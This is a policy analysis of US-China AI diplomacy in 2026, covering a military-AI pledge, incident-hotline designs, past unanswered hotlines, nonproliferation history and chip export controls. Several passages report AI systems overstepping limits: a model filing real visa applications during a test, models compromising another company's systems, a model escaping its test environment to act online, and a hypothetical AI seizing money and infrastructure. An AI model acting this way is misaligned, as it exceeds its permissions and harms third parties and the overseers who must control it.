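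The more obvious difference is the name for the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term, and said both sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement, issued a day later, used "AI" wherever the American one used "SI". Either Beijing dropped the agreed term within a day or it had never promised to change its own usage.

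An official looking for an excuse could claim that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident", because researchers normally use "superintelligence" (SI) for a system far more capable than any human. That reading is weak because the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, and a shared definition would rule it out.

Even so, the September agreement is better documented than some earlier Chinese promises. In 1997 Washington announced that China would end its nuclear cooperation with Iran, but Beijing publicly denied giving that assurance. This time each government published the same commitment in its own words. On 28 September Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

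Trump sounded less committed than his negotiators. Two days before Xi's arrival, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Prescott, 2026, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*). After the meetings, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments" from the summit (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). That is nearly true, since Bessent had made his proposal the weekend before, but China publicly accepted it during the summit week.

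### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent set out what he expected from the next summit. The two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and would move ahead with the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The mood was warm, with hand-holding and a brief hug, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into a definition.

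The next day Bessent gave a more specific account on CNBC, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip but described it in two ways. He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and at another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

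The wider version seems to cover a drone that picks its own target, or a missile-defence system that fires before an operator can react, while the narrower one would allow both as long as a person had ordered the operation. Governments already expect their commanders to decide when to start a major operation, so the narrower promise probably changes very little. Bessent also said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", which suggests the narrower version is closer to what the leaders discussed.

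The public evidence for the pledge is Bessent's account. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for joint work on the security risks of AI and for humans to stay in control of it. These remarks are consistent with Bessent's account but do not confirm it, because Xi had said much the same in Washington in September, before anyone announced a military pledge. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) describes an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The two governments do not appear to have published a joint text on military AI, whereas Biden and Xi's 2024 meeting in Lima produced a written sentence about human control of nuclear weapons.

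It is also unclear whether the working session promised for November took place. Officials may have met quietly, or both governments may be counting the presidents' conversation as the "next exchange". A talk between presidents would be a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists, because only specialists can compare ways of testing a model.

### How an incident channel would work

Researchers had proposed such a line well before Bessent did. Lucy Luo, a visiting researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, had studied the feasibility of a US-China AI hotline in an earlier role, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Lucy Luo*. In 2024 Lawfare published two scenarios for its use. In one, an American autonomous weapon loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China that anything the weapon does next is unintended. In the other, China learns that an advanced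 AI in a third country is gathering money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The two governments may have only minutes to act together.

The governments have not said which of these, if either, their channel would cover. The fullest public design comes from Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group. They wrote between the May summit and Bessent's proposal, and described their ideas as provisional. There is no sign that either government has adopted them, but they show what officials still have to decide.

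An incident channel needs a definition of an incident. Elmgren and Koh suggest defining it as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly or falls into the wrong hands, and which endangers life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. Their examples include criminals stealing a powerful model and a compromised AI attacking infrastructure in several countries. They exclude slow problems, such as a model gradually becoming less reliable.

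That threshold would exclude most of what went wrong in 2026. During tests in May and August, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026), and the incident did not warrant an emergency call to Beijing. In the summer, an OpenAI security test with weak safeguards let models compromise another AI company's systems, which was more serious but probably still below the threshold.

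A low threshold would not work either. In late September AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of cases of unexpected model behaviour, according to an Axios report that Prescott cites. If even a small share of those went through the channel, the urgent ones would be hard to pick out. But if officials reserve the channel for catastrophes, they may never use it, and the people on duty will not know one another when an emergency comes. Elmgren and Koh propose keeping a high threshold for alerts and holding regular non-emergency exchanges on the same channel.

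The governments must also decide who will handle each end of the channel. Prescott cites a report that it may amount to Bessent and He Lifeng calling each other in a crisis. Both men can reach their presidents quickly, which is valuable in an emergency, but neither is a specialist in AI, so each would need someone to explain what the other was describing. Elmgren and Koh would rather give the American end to the State Department, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models from the main American laboratories. The Chinese end would go to the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which oversees safety assessments of Chinese models. They prefer civilian agencies because military contacts tend to be disrupted first when relations worsen.

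Elmgren and Koh would make every notification voluntary and limit it to technical facts, without intelligence or accusations. A voluntary system is easier to agree on, but it leaves each government free to stay silent when the facts are embarrassing. Governments would also sometimes have good reason to hold back, because a detailed warning that an AI has found a flaw in widely used software would tell the other country's hackers where to look before anyone had fixed it.

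Nobody has said what should follow an alert. A second IAPS proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* by Godek and Elmgren, would add a standing dialogue in which officials agree on definitions and notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants the governments to go further and define "red lines" on matters such as AI-assisted hacking and the theft of models.

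Finally, a government can report only the incidents it knows about. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told American developers to disclose incidents immediately, but companies may not notice them. After OpenAI's accident in the summer, developers found similar cases at other firms that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed, according to Matias and Zhang. The Force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process. If he also ran the American end of the channel, the channel would lose the civilian character that Elmgren and Koh recommend.

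### Hotlines that went unanswered

The two countries already have a hotline between their capitals and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries. The second needs 48 hours' notice for a call, which makes it useless for an AI incident that unfolds in minutes. China's use of both lines in past crises is also discouraging.

- In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered.
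- In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island, and calls again went unanswered.
- In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China cancelled several sets of military talks in protest and left the Defense Telephone Link dormant, though it never formally suspended it.
- In February 2023 Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link about a Chinese balloon over the United States. The Chinese military did not connect the call.

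Elmgren and Koh give most of this history. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, adds Austin's call and fears that an AI hotline could fail in the same way.

In each case Beijing was either angry with Washington or facing an accusation from it, and it refused to talk to show displeasure or avoid an awkward conversation. An AI accident that clearly threatened both countries would give China less reason to stay silent, but few incidents would look so clear in the first hour. If software running on American servers attacked Chinese banks, officials in Beijing would not know whether they were dealing with a runaway model, a criminal or the US government. Elmgren and Koh would send hostile acts by states to other channels, which is sensible but works only once somebody knows who is responsible.

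Godek and Elmgren draw a more hopeful lesson from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such contacts last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. Their argument supports routine exchanges, but it does not show that either side would answer a call in a crisis.

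Beijing may be growing more willing to use crisis lines. After the May summit, Xi said the two countries should make good use of their diplomatic and military channels, and in September the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. The Chinese statement on the memorandum gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

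### How ambitious should the dialogue be?

Prescott, of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Trump and Xi wasted the September summit. That week OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after one escaped its test environment and took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic reported that its newest model showed misaligned behaviour at least 1.5 per cent of the time. Trump gathered the heads of AI companies for a state dinner but did not use the occasion to negotiate safeguards with Xi. Prescott writes that people will remember the summit as "a fatal blunder" if a more harmful incident comes before governments act.

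Before the summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted in *AI Safety* that it would bring little agreement. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as a way to compete globally, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

MacCarthy and Schonander had argued in July for keeping expectations low. They want specialists to meet regularly and compare how they test models for dangerous abilities, make them do what users intend, and keep them inside secure environments. Neither side would offer a concession in return for the other's restraint. They say red lines or limits on releasing models could come later, once the governments trust each other more. They reject the approach of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who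 wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities.

Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people involved in AI safety or unofficial dialogues, to score twelve possible topics for feasibility and value. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics included chemical, biological and nuclear threats, controls on models' biological abilities, and non-state actors.

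The sample is small, at thirteen people, and drawn largely from one man's contacts. The split between the groups is still informative because the pessimists were the ones who had negotiated with Beijing for a government. But they may have been judging by past failures and underestimating how much Mythos had changed Chinese thinking. Singer, who works on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks there will never be a good time for this diplomacy but that 2026 is much better than 2024. Xiao (2026), at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues similarly in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical cooperation alongside competition.

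Advocates of a hard line worry instead that long negotiations delay action, and that both governments may like to be seen talking while doing nothing. The two governments may also use the same words for different things. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users, or protecting Chinese industry and the state from foreign threats. Kimmel accepts much of this but still favours talks on dangers that both countries share.

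Prescott agrees with the advocates of modest talks more than his tone suggests, since he would accept an understanding under which each country acted "in parallel". They differ mainly over urgency and whether restraint can last without a promise from the other side. Events in September gave some support to each view. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and Sam Altman slowed some of OpenAI's work, both without any Chinese commitment. But Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. If that fear grows, American companies may stop holding back unless they have some assurance about China.

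The modest plan is more realistic for now. Bessent's speech of 10 November largely matched it, and neither president has shown much willingness to accept limits. But the plan is hard to defend if the specialists do not meet. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process".

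### What outsiders could check

Either government can show that the dialogue is meeting by announcing a session and saying who attended, which makes this the easiest thing to establish. Doubts about the November session remain only because neither government has clearly done so.

The two governments can check that the incident channel works by making test calls at unannounced times and recording how long the other side takes to answer. Outsiders would learn the results only if someone published them. Nobody could infer much from an unused channel, because there might have been no accidents or a government might have concealed one. If notifications are voluntary, concealing an accident would not violate the agreement.

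Washington can check what it is told about testing more easily than Beijing can, because American specialists can download most Chinese models and run the tests themselves. Chinese specialists cannot download Mythos, so they would have to rely on what American officials and companies told them. Beijing may come to resent this imbalance or use it to argue for access to American models.

Outsiders can also partly check whether Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors is being met. Anyone can see when a company publishes a model for download. A theft is much harder to detect, and the victim may have reasons to hide it.

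The military pledge is the hardest to verify, for the same reasons as the Lima statement. It also depends on the meaning of "major", much as a 2015 agreement depended on intent. In that agreement, the two governments promised not to steal commercial secrets through hacking to give their own companies an advantage. Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge what a hacker had intended.

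Trump and Xi could at least put the pledge in writing, which would make it easier to cite. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

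## Do talks close off options? The arguments tested on the six cases

The debate over negotiating with China has changed much less in thirty years than the subjects of the talks. In 1997 critics said that negotiations gave American officials a reason not to punish Chinese missile exports. In 2026 critics made much the same complaint about negotiations, this time over Chinese telecoms firms and data-centre equipment.

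### The hard line

Milhollin (1997) makes the argument most bluntly in *Hearing on China's Role in the Spread of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, where he told senators that engagement had "run out of gas". China refused to discuss its missile and chemical exports unless Washington would also discuss American arms sales to Taiwan, and he thought China could refuse because it saw no risk in exporting. He wanted "linkage", under which the United States would cooperate with China only if China's export practices improved.

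He offered two comparisons. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the State Department had argued for using trade to keep its influence over Saddam Hussein, and American pilots later risked their lives to destroy factories full of Western equipment. In 1994, by contrast, Washington threatened 100 per cent tariffs on more than $1 billion of Chinese goods unless China stopped copying American inventions, and Beijing backed down.

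The tariff case is good evidence that threats influence Beijing, but it does not count against negotiating, since the threat worked by producing a negotiated agreement. Milhollin also gave up on the talks too soon. Washington sanctioned some of the sellers of chemicals six weeks after he complained that officials were holding back finished studies of those exports. China cancelled the uranium conversion plant it had agreed to sell Iran six months after he called the negotiations "effectively dead". He had warned that Beijing was using that sale to pressure Washington into nuclear cooperation, which he considered close to blackmail. Beijing did get the cooperation, but nobody outside China knows whether it had been bluffing about the plant.

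James Lilley is harder to classify. He told the U.S. Senate hearing that Chinese leaders did not think Washington was serious, and he blamed threats that it had failed to carry out. In 1993 the Clinton administration tied China's normal tariff treatment to human rights, and a year later it dropped the condition. Lilley wanted fewer threats and more credible ones. But he also wanted more contact with the Chinese military and a search for shared goals, starting with North Korea. His model was the 1980s, when the two countries worked together against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

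In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) makes the more sweeping argument that talks about arsenals cannot succeed at all. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while China and Russia want to replace it and are building nuclear weapons for that purpose, so they will refuse any limit that matters. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official at the National Institute for Public Policy, cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when countries need it least. He adds that the Soviet Union's greatest build-up of large missiles came after it signed the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. In his view, false hopes for arms control delay the modernisation of US forces.

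China's refusal to limit its warheads fits this argument, but the argument would also have ruled out the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles during the Cold War. Two governments whose aims generally conflict can still both want to be rid of one particular danger. Trachtenberg favours "open and regular communications" with Beijing and Moscow, and objects only when a dialogue turns into a negotiation. He would therefore have little reason to oppose an AI incident channel, since it imposes no limits.

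In *Leveraging Strength into Peace*, Ford (2024) says arms control is "in a coma" but not dead. Ford ran arms control policy at the State Department for part of Trump's first term. He argues that friends do not need arms control and mortal enemies cannot manage it, so it is useful to rivals in between, who distrust each other but can still strike a deal. He thinks the United States and China might still be in that range, but that Beijing lacks a reason to negotiate. He would give it one by expanding American forces and the factories that make warheads.

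The urgency comes from the growth Ford expects in the Russian and Chinese arsenals. When Washington settled the size of its present force in 2010, Russia could deploy 1,550 long-range warheads under New START and China had at most about 300. Ford expects the two countries to have about 3,050 together by 2035, roughly two-thirds more than those combined figures.

Ford's precedent is the missile dispute of the 1980s. NATO decided in 1979 to match new Soviet missiles in Europe and began deploying its own in 1983 despite large protests, and a 1987 treaty abolished both. But Reagan had proposed abolishing them in November 1981, two years before deployment began, so the precedent supports building and bargaining at the same time. The process also took eight years, and Ford says the United States now lacks the capacity to produce the weapons it needs. China could add several hundred warheads before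 the pressure had an effect. It might also respond to an American build-up by building faster, since it already worries that its forces might not survive an attack.

### The case for engagement

Einhorn answered in 1997 that the United States needed China's help. China had nuclear weapons and a veto in the UN Security Council, and its firms made many of the goods that the United States wanted to keep from Iran and Pakistan. He told the U.S. Senate that China's willingness to help might "often make the crucial difference between success and failure". He cited its help with the 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea and its support in 1995 for making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent.

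Einhorn also explained why penalties alone would not stop all the exports. Some were Chinese policy, which pressure might change. Others went out because China had no working system for controlling goods with both civilian and military uses, so factories and trading firms decided for themselves what to sell. Sanctions might persuade Beijing that it needed such a system, but Chinese officials would still have to learn how to run one. He wanted American and Chinese specialists to work together on that.

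Einhorn himself saw the weak point in this. He said that if Beijing neglected its controls for long enough, the neglect would become deliberate, but he did not say how long that would take. Twenty years later, another State Department official was making the same complaint about the same kind of exports.

China's importance is Einhorn's best argument for talking, but the more an American government needs China, the more it will hesitate to penalise it. This need weakened Washington's position during the ring magnet dispute, when Christopher needed China's help on Korea.

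He thought Washington could use both talks and sanctions. He called sanctions "a complementary tool", and the threat of them had helped to settle the ring magnet dispute. Milhollin wanted penalties because they would give China a reason to talk. The two men disagreed more about whether the State Department could be trusted to apply pressure than about whether to combine pressure with talks.

### Congress, the president and the temptation to fudge

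Congress has usually preferred pressure, while presidents have preferred discretion. Congress's sanctions laws and certification requirements both depend on a decision by the executive. Delaying that decision holds off sanctions under the former but holds up cooperation under the latter.

A sanctions law imposes no penalty until officials make a finding, so delay helps the exporter. Officials took eight years to find that China had sent Pakistan complete M-11 missiles, and the finding came with a waiver. Under a certification duty, delay hurts China because it gets no benefit until the president signs. American reactor sales stayed blocked for almost 13 years while presidents declined to certify China.

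In 1998 Clinton complained that automatic sanctions tempt officials to "fudge" the facts. Senator Helms used the remark against him at a hearing that June, published as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Chinese Missile Proliferation* (1998), and gave an example. In July 1995 his committee had obtained a draft of the arms control agency's annual report to Congress. The draft expressed concern about a "possible past transfer of M-11 missiles" and said that the government was "urgently seeking clarification". After the White House edited it, the report mentioned only "M-11 related transfers" and promised continued monitoring. According to Helms, every other agency had approved the original wording.

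The edit mattered legally because Washington had already penalised China for M-11-related equipment but not for complete missiles. Written evidence of reluctance is seldom this good, but it does not show that the White House was protecting its talks with Beijing. Helms himself blamed the satellite business, since the heavier sanctions would have ended export licences for Hughes and Loral satellites due to fly on Chinese rockets. He also released an internal White House memorandum, according to which sanctions over the C-802 missiles in Iran might hold up one such launch.

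A third possibility is honest doubt about the evidence. Gordon Oehler, who had recently retired as the CIA's senior official on weapons proliferation, had no such doubt. He told the committee that China had delivered 34 M-11s in November 1992.

Helms conceded that no administration had ever willingly imposed sanctions it thought would do more harm than good. The size of the penalty therefore matters. Lilley and Einhorn disagreed about much else in 1997, but both told the senators that the penalties often failed to fit the offence. Milhollin wanted larger penalties, and would have barred sensitive American exports to all companies controlled by the Chinese government for a year if any one of them contributed to proliferation. If officials were already shading the facts to avoid a large penalty, a larger one would probably have given them more reason to do it. A severe penalty is less useful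 as an option than a modest one if officials dread imposing it.

### Binding commitments

None of the six negotiations has left the United States legally bound to China on a matter it cared about. The test ban comes closest, but the Senate never ratified it. The AI statements of 2024 and 2026 are promises that either government can drop.

The deal that came closest to legally closing off an option was never completed. By 1998 the Clinton administration had invited China to join the Missile Technology Control Regime. Milhollin warned the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that under American law, membership would shield Chinese aerospace companies from missile sanctions even if they sold whole missiles to Iran. Washington would have given up a penalty in return for a promise from a government that had broken similar promises. China did not join the regime, and Washington was still sanctioning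 Chinese missile suppliers in 2025.

Given China's record, Oehler wanted future agreements to give the United States "an easy out" if Beijing resisted verification or ignored its commitments. An exit clause is easy to write, but it also lets the other side leave.

### Concessions traded away

The nuclear bargain of 1997 and 1998 is the clearest case of talks closing off options, because Washington could not take back the reactor technology that followed. The missile waivers were easier to reverse, as the new sanctions of 2001 showed.

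Washington has also given leverage away without asking Beijing for anything. Between 1996 and 1998 the Clinton administration moved satellite export licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department. State had treated a missile-related part as controlled even when it was inside a satellite. Commerce no longer counted the part as a separate item once it was built in, so the lighter missile sanctions no longer stopped the export. Milhollin thought this removed the main deterrent, because launching American satellites was among the most lucrative work a Chinese aerospace company could get. Congress voted later in 1998 to move the licensing back to State.

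A more recent bargain is better designed. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The following month, when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, Washington agreed to suspend this "Affiliates Rule" for a year. In return China agreed to pause sweeping controls on rare earths, according to the White House account in Fortune (2025). Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need for magnets, chips and weapons, and China processes over 90 per cent of them. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* noted that many people saw bargaining over a published export rule as a break with past practice.

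The rule comes back into force when the suspension ends, unless officials act to stop it. After the 1994 waiver, by contrast, Washington needed a new offence and a new finding before it could impose sanctions again. But the end date preserves the option only if officials eventually let the suspension expire. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) postponed the rule's return to 10 January 2027. China extended its own suspension of controls on 16 American companies and organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

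### When waiting is cheap

An example with invented numbers shows when talks waste time. Suppose a country still has 60 missiles to deliver to a customer and ships five a month. Washington can impose a penalty that has a 40 per cent chance of stopping the deliveries immediately, or hold six months of talks that have a 30 per cent chance of stopping them at the end. If the talks fail, it can still impose the penalty with the same chance of success.

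If Washington imposes a penalty now, there is a 60 per cent chance that all 60 missiles arrive, for an average of 36. If it talks first while deliveries continue, 30 missiles arrive during the talks. The other 30 arrive only if the talks and the later penalty both fail, which has a 42 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6), so the average is 42.6. If the seller pauses deliveries during the talks, all 60 missiles have a 42 per cent chance of arriving, and the average falls to 25.2.

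| Invented example | Missiles delivered on average |
|---|---|
| Penalty now | 36.0 |
| Six months of talks, then the penalty; deliveries continue | 42.6 |
| Six months of talks, then the penalty; deliveries pause | 25.2 |
| Six months of talks, then a weaker penalty (10 per cent chance); deliveries pause | 37.8 |

Washington therefore loses little by waiting when the other side stops in the meantime and the penalty keeps its force. With these numbers, it would have done better to act at once only if more than 18 deliveries took place during the talks. If the penalty weakens, waiting is the worse choice even if deliveries stop completely. Lilley described that problem in 1997, when he said that China could by then buy elsewhere what Washington had withheld in 1991.

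A government can also impose the penalty and negotiate at the same time, as Washington did in 1993 and 1994. In the example, doing both gives an average of 30.6, provided the penalty does not spoil the talks. Einhorn and Milhollin disagreed about whether it would.

Waiting did little harm in the case of the ring magnets, because they had all reached Pakistan before the talks began. It did more harm in the case of the missile factory at Rawalpindi, because every month of Chinese help brought the factory closer to production, and Pakistan would keep it even if the help stopped. Washington did not act on such help until November 2000, when it waived the penalty. An earlier penalty might not have worked either, since many Chinese firms kept exporting after Washington had sanctioned them.

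Trachtenberg's worry that talks delay modernisation applies less well to China. Until 2026, talks on China's arsenal consisted of little more than one meeting in 2023, which can hardly have delayed American weapons programmes. Ford blames the state of those programmes on a broader optimism after the Cold War and a cautious culture in the nuclear laboratories.

### Reluctance

The trade talks of 2025 and 2026 provide the best recent evidence that officials hold back to protect negotiations. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Washington had paused new curbs on technology exports to avoid disrupting trade talks and to help Trump get a meeting with Xi. The Commerce Department's export control bureau had been told to avoid tough moves on China, according to *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says* (2025), a Reuters story in The Star. Reuters could not confirm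 the Financial Times report.

In February 2026, Reuters gave a fuller account based on its own sources, which The Standard ran as *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit*. It reported that the administration had shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations, restrictions on Chinese equipment in American data centres, and measures against Chinese routers, trucks and buses. After the October truce, superiors told the office responsible for foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". The Commerce Department replied that it was actively using its powers against such threats.

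All of these measures remained lawful, and one source thought officials might revive some of them if relations worsened. But Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, objected that Beijing was gaining new leverage over American telecoms and data centres just as Washington was trying to escape Beijing's leverage over rare earths. The delay mattered because companies were building data centres quickly, and equipment is much harder to remove once installed than to keep out.

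Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, attributed the restraint to China's leverage over rare earths. China had made clear that it took "stabilization" to mean no more export controls, and it could cut off rare earths if Washington disagreed. "It ties the president's hands," she said. This complicates the case against talks. If she is right, walking out would not have freed the president, because China would still have controlled the minerals. Talks may have added to the restraint, though, by creating summits that nobody wanted to spoil.

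If summits were the obstacle, the measures should return once a summit has passed, but if rare earths were the obstacle, the measures should stay on hold until the United States finds other suppliers. Neither explains part of the delay, which began before the truce. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had moved slowly on the measures for much of 2025, saying he needed support from the White House and the Commerce secretary.

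### Chips for safety

AI chips test these arguments most directly because they are what Beijing has most wanted from Washington in AI talks. Under a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its export controls on advanced chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer thinks Washington should reject any such deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He also considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition unrealistic and undesirable. MacCarthy and Schonander say Washington should not even consider offering better chips in return for limits on China's open models.

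The idea has some merit. China made its largest nuclear concessions in 1997 because it wanted American reactors, and the 2024 talks in Geneva made no progress partly because Washington had nothing comparable to offer. But the deal would be uneven, because China would keep the chips whatever it did after delivery, while Washington would depend on a safety promise it could hardly check. The chips would also help China train more powerful models, which would make a broken promise more dangerous.

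Singer bases his own case on shared interest, because he thinks both governments now accept that the most extreme risks are real and that neither can contain them alone. If so, Washington need not offer China incentives to test its models for such dangers. Incentives might still get China to do more than it would for its own reasons, but Washington would find it hard to tell which safety measures they had produced.

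Rented computing power would be safer to trade, because a data centre outside China can cut off a customer, but Washington could not take back a model the customer had already trained.

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, would keep export controls separate from AI safety talks. He wants tighter controls to preserve the largest possible American lead, and says that even an escalation would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, agree that the safety talks should not cover export controls, but add that Washington should not use the talks to hold back Chinese models. McGuire's position is harder for China to accept, because he would be asking it to accept limits from a government that was openly trying to keep it behind.

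### The chip decisions of 2025 and 2026

Washington has loosened and tightened its chip controls without any public bargain over safety. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell its H200 to China but kept its top products off limits. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) said the H200 was at least a generation ahead of China's best chip and asked how far Trump would go to steady relations with Xi.

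There were possible motives besides diplomacy. In April 2025 the White House paused planned curbs on the H20, a weaker chip, after Nvidia promised to invest in American data centres, according to a source quoted by Michigan Public (2025). On that account, Nvidia obtained the kind of restraint that critics usually blame on talks with Beijing, although the government required licences for the H20 soon afterwards.

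The H200 decision may also have done less harm than its critics feared. According to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of the chips because they were trying to build their own. He was defending his own administration, but if he was right, few H200s had left US control. Washington could still stop licensing the rest.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting time on them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will supply a "significant volume" of computing power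 to a company headquartered in China. The same applies if the company is from Macau or another place under an American arms embargo.

Data centres that already serve such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days or face export restrictions. Exporters also need licences to send the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are largely exempt. The rule does not apply to the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

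The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule and said China had been exploiting such loopholes for years. The Commerce Department had said in early 2025 that it would replace a Biden-era rule on chip exports, but did nothing until that Monday. Meanwhile, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The 90-day requirement may partly make up for the delay, but it cannot undo the training that Chinese companies have already done.

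*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that Beijing condemned the rule and promised to take any necessary countermeasures. Beijing did not cancel the summit, and Bessent said afterwards that the rivalry over AI would not affect the pledge on military decisions.

This is good evidence for McGuire's limited claim, because Washington tightened an important control and the two presidents still discussed AI safety the same week. The rule's authorship also supports the claim. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent runs the Treasury and also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so he was well placed to stop the rule if he had thought it would wreck the dialogue.

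The order of events also counts against the idea that AI safety talks constrain Washington. Officials shelved their technology measures in 2025 and early 2026, before the new AI dialogue existed, and issued the chip rule two months after the dialogue's first session. Trade talks and the threat to rare earth supplies better explain the earlier restraint.

The talks may still have had an effect. Without a summit to protect, the administration might have issued the rule months earlier or stopped H200 sales as well. The timing also doesn't show why the administration acted when it did. The Korea Times described a Commerce Department scrambling to answer reports that it had ignored smuggling, and a commerce secretary under intense pressure after the head of Nvidia resigned in a scandal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions predictions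 of intense scrutiny from Congress. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over chip sales and that officials were preparing for a Chinese response.

Trump also often threatens or penalises Beijing just before he meets Xi. If that explains the new control, the approaching talks produced it instead of preventing it, and Trump could still trade it away. The department will decide licence applications case by case, so it could weaken the rule considerably without repealing it. The Affiliates Rule will give an earlier sign. It is due back in force on 10 January 2027, a few weeks after Trump and Xi meet in Miami, unless Washington suspends it again.
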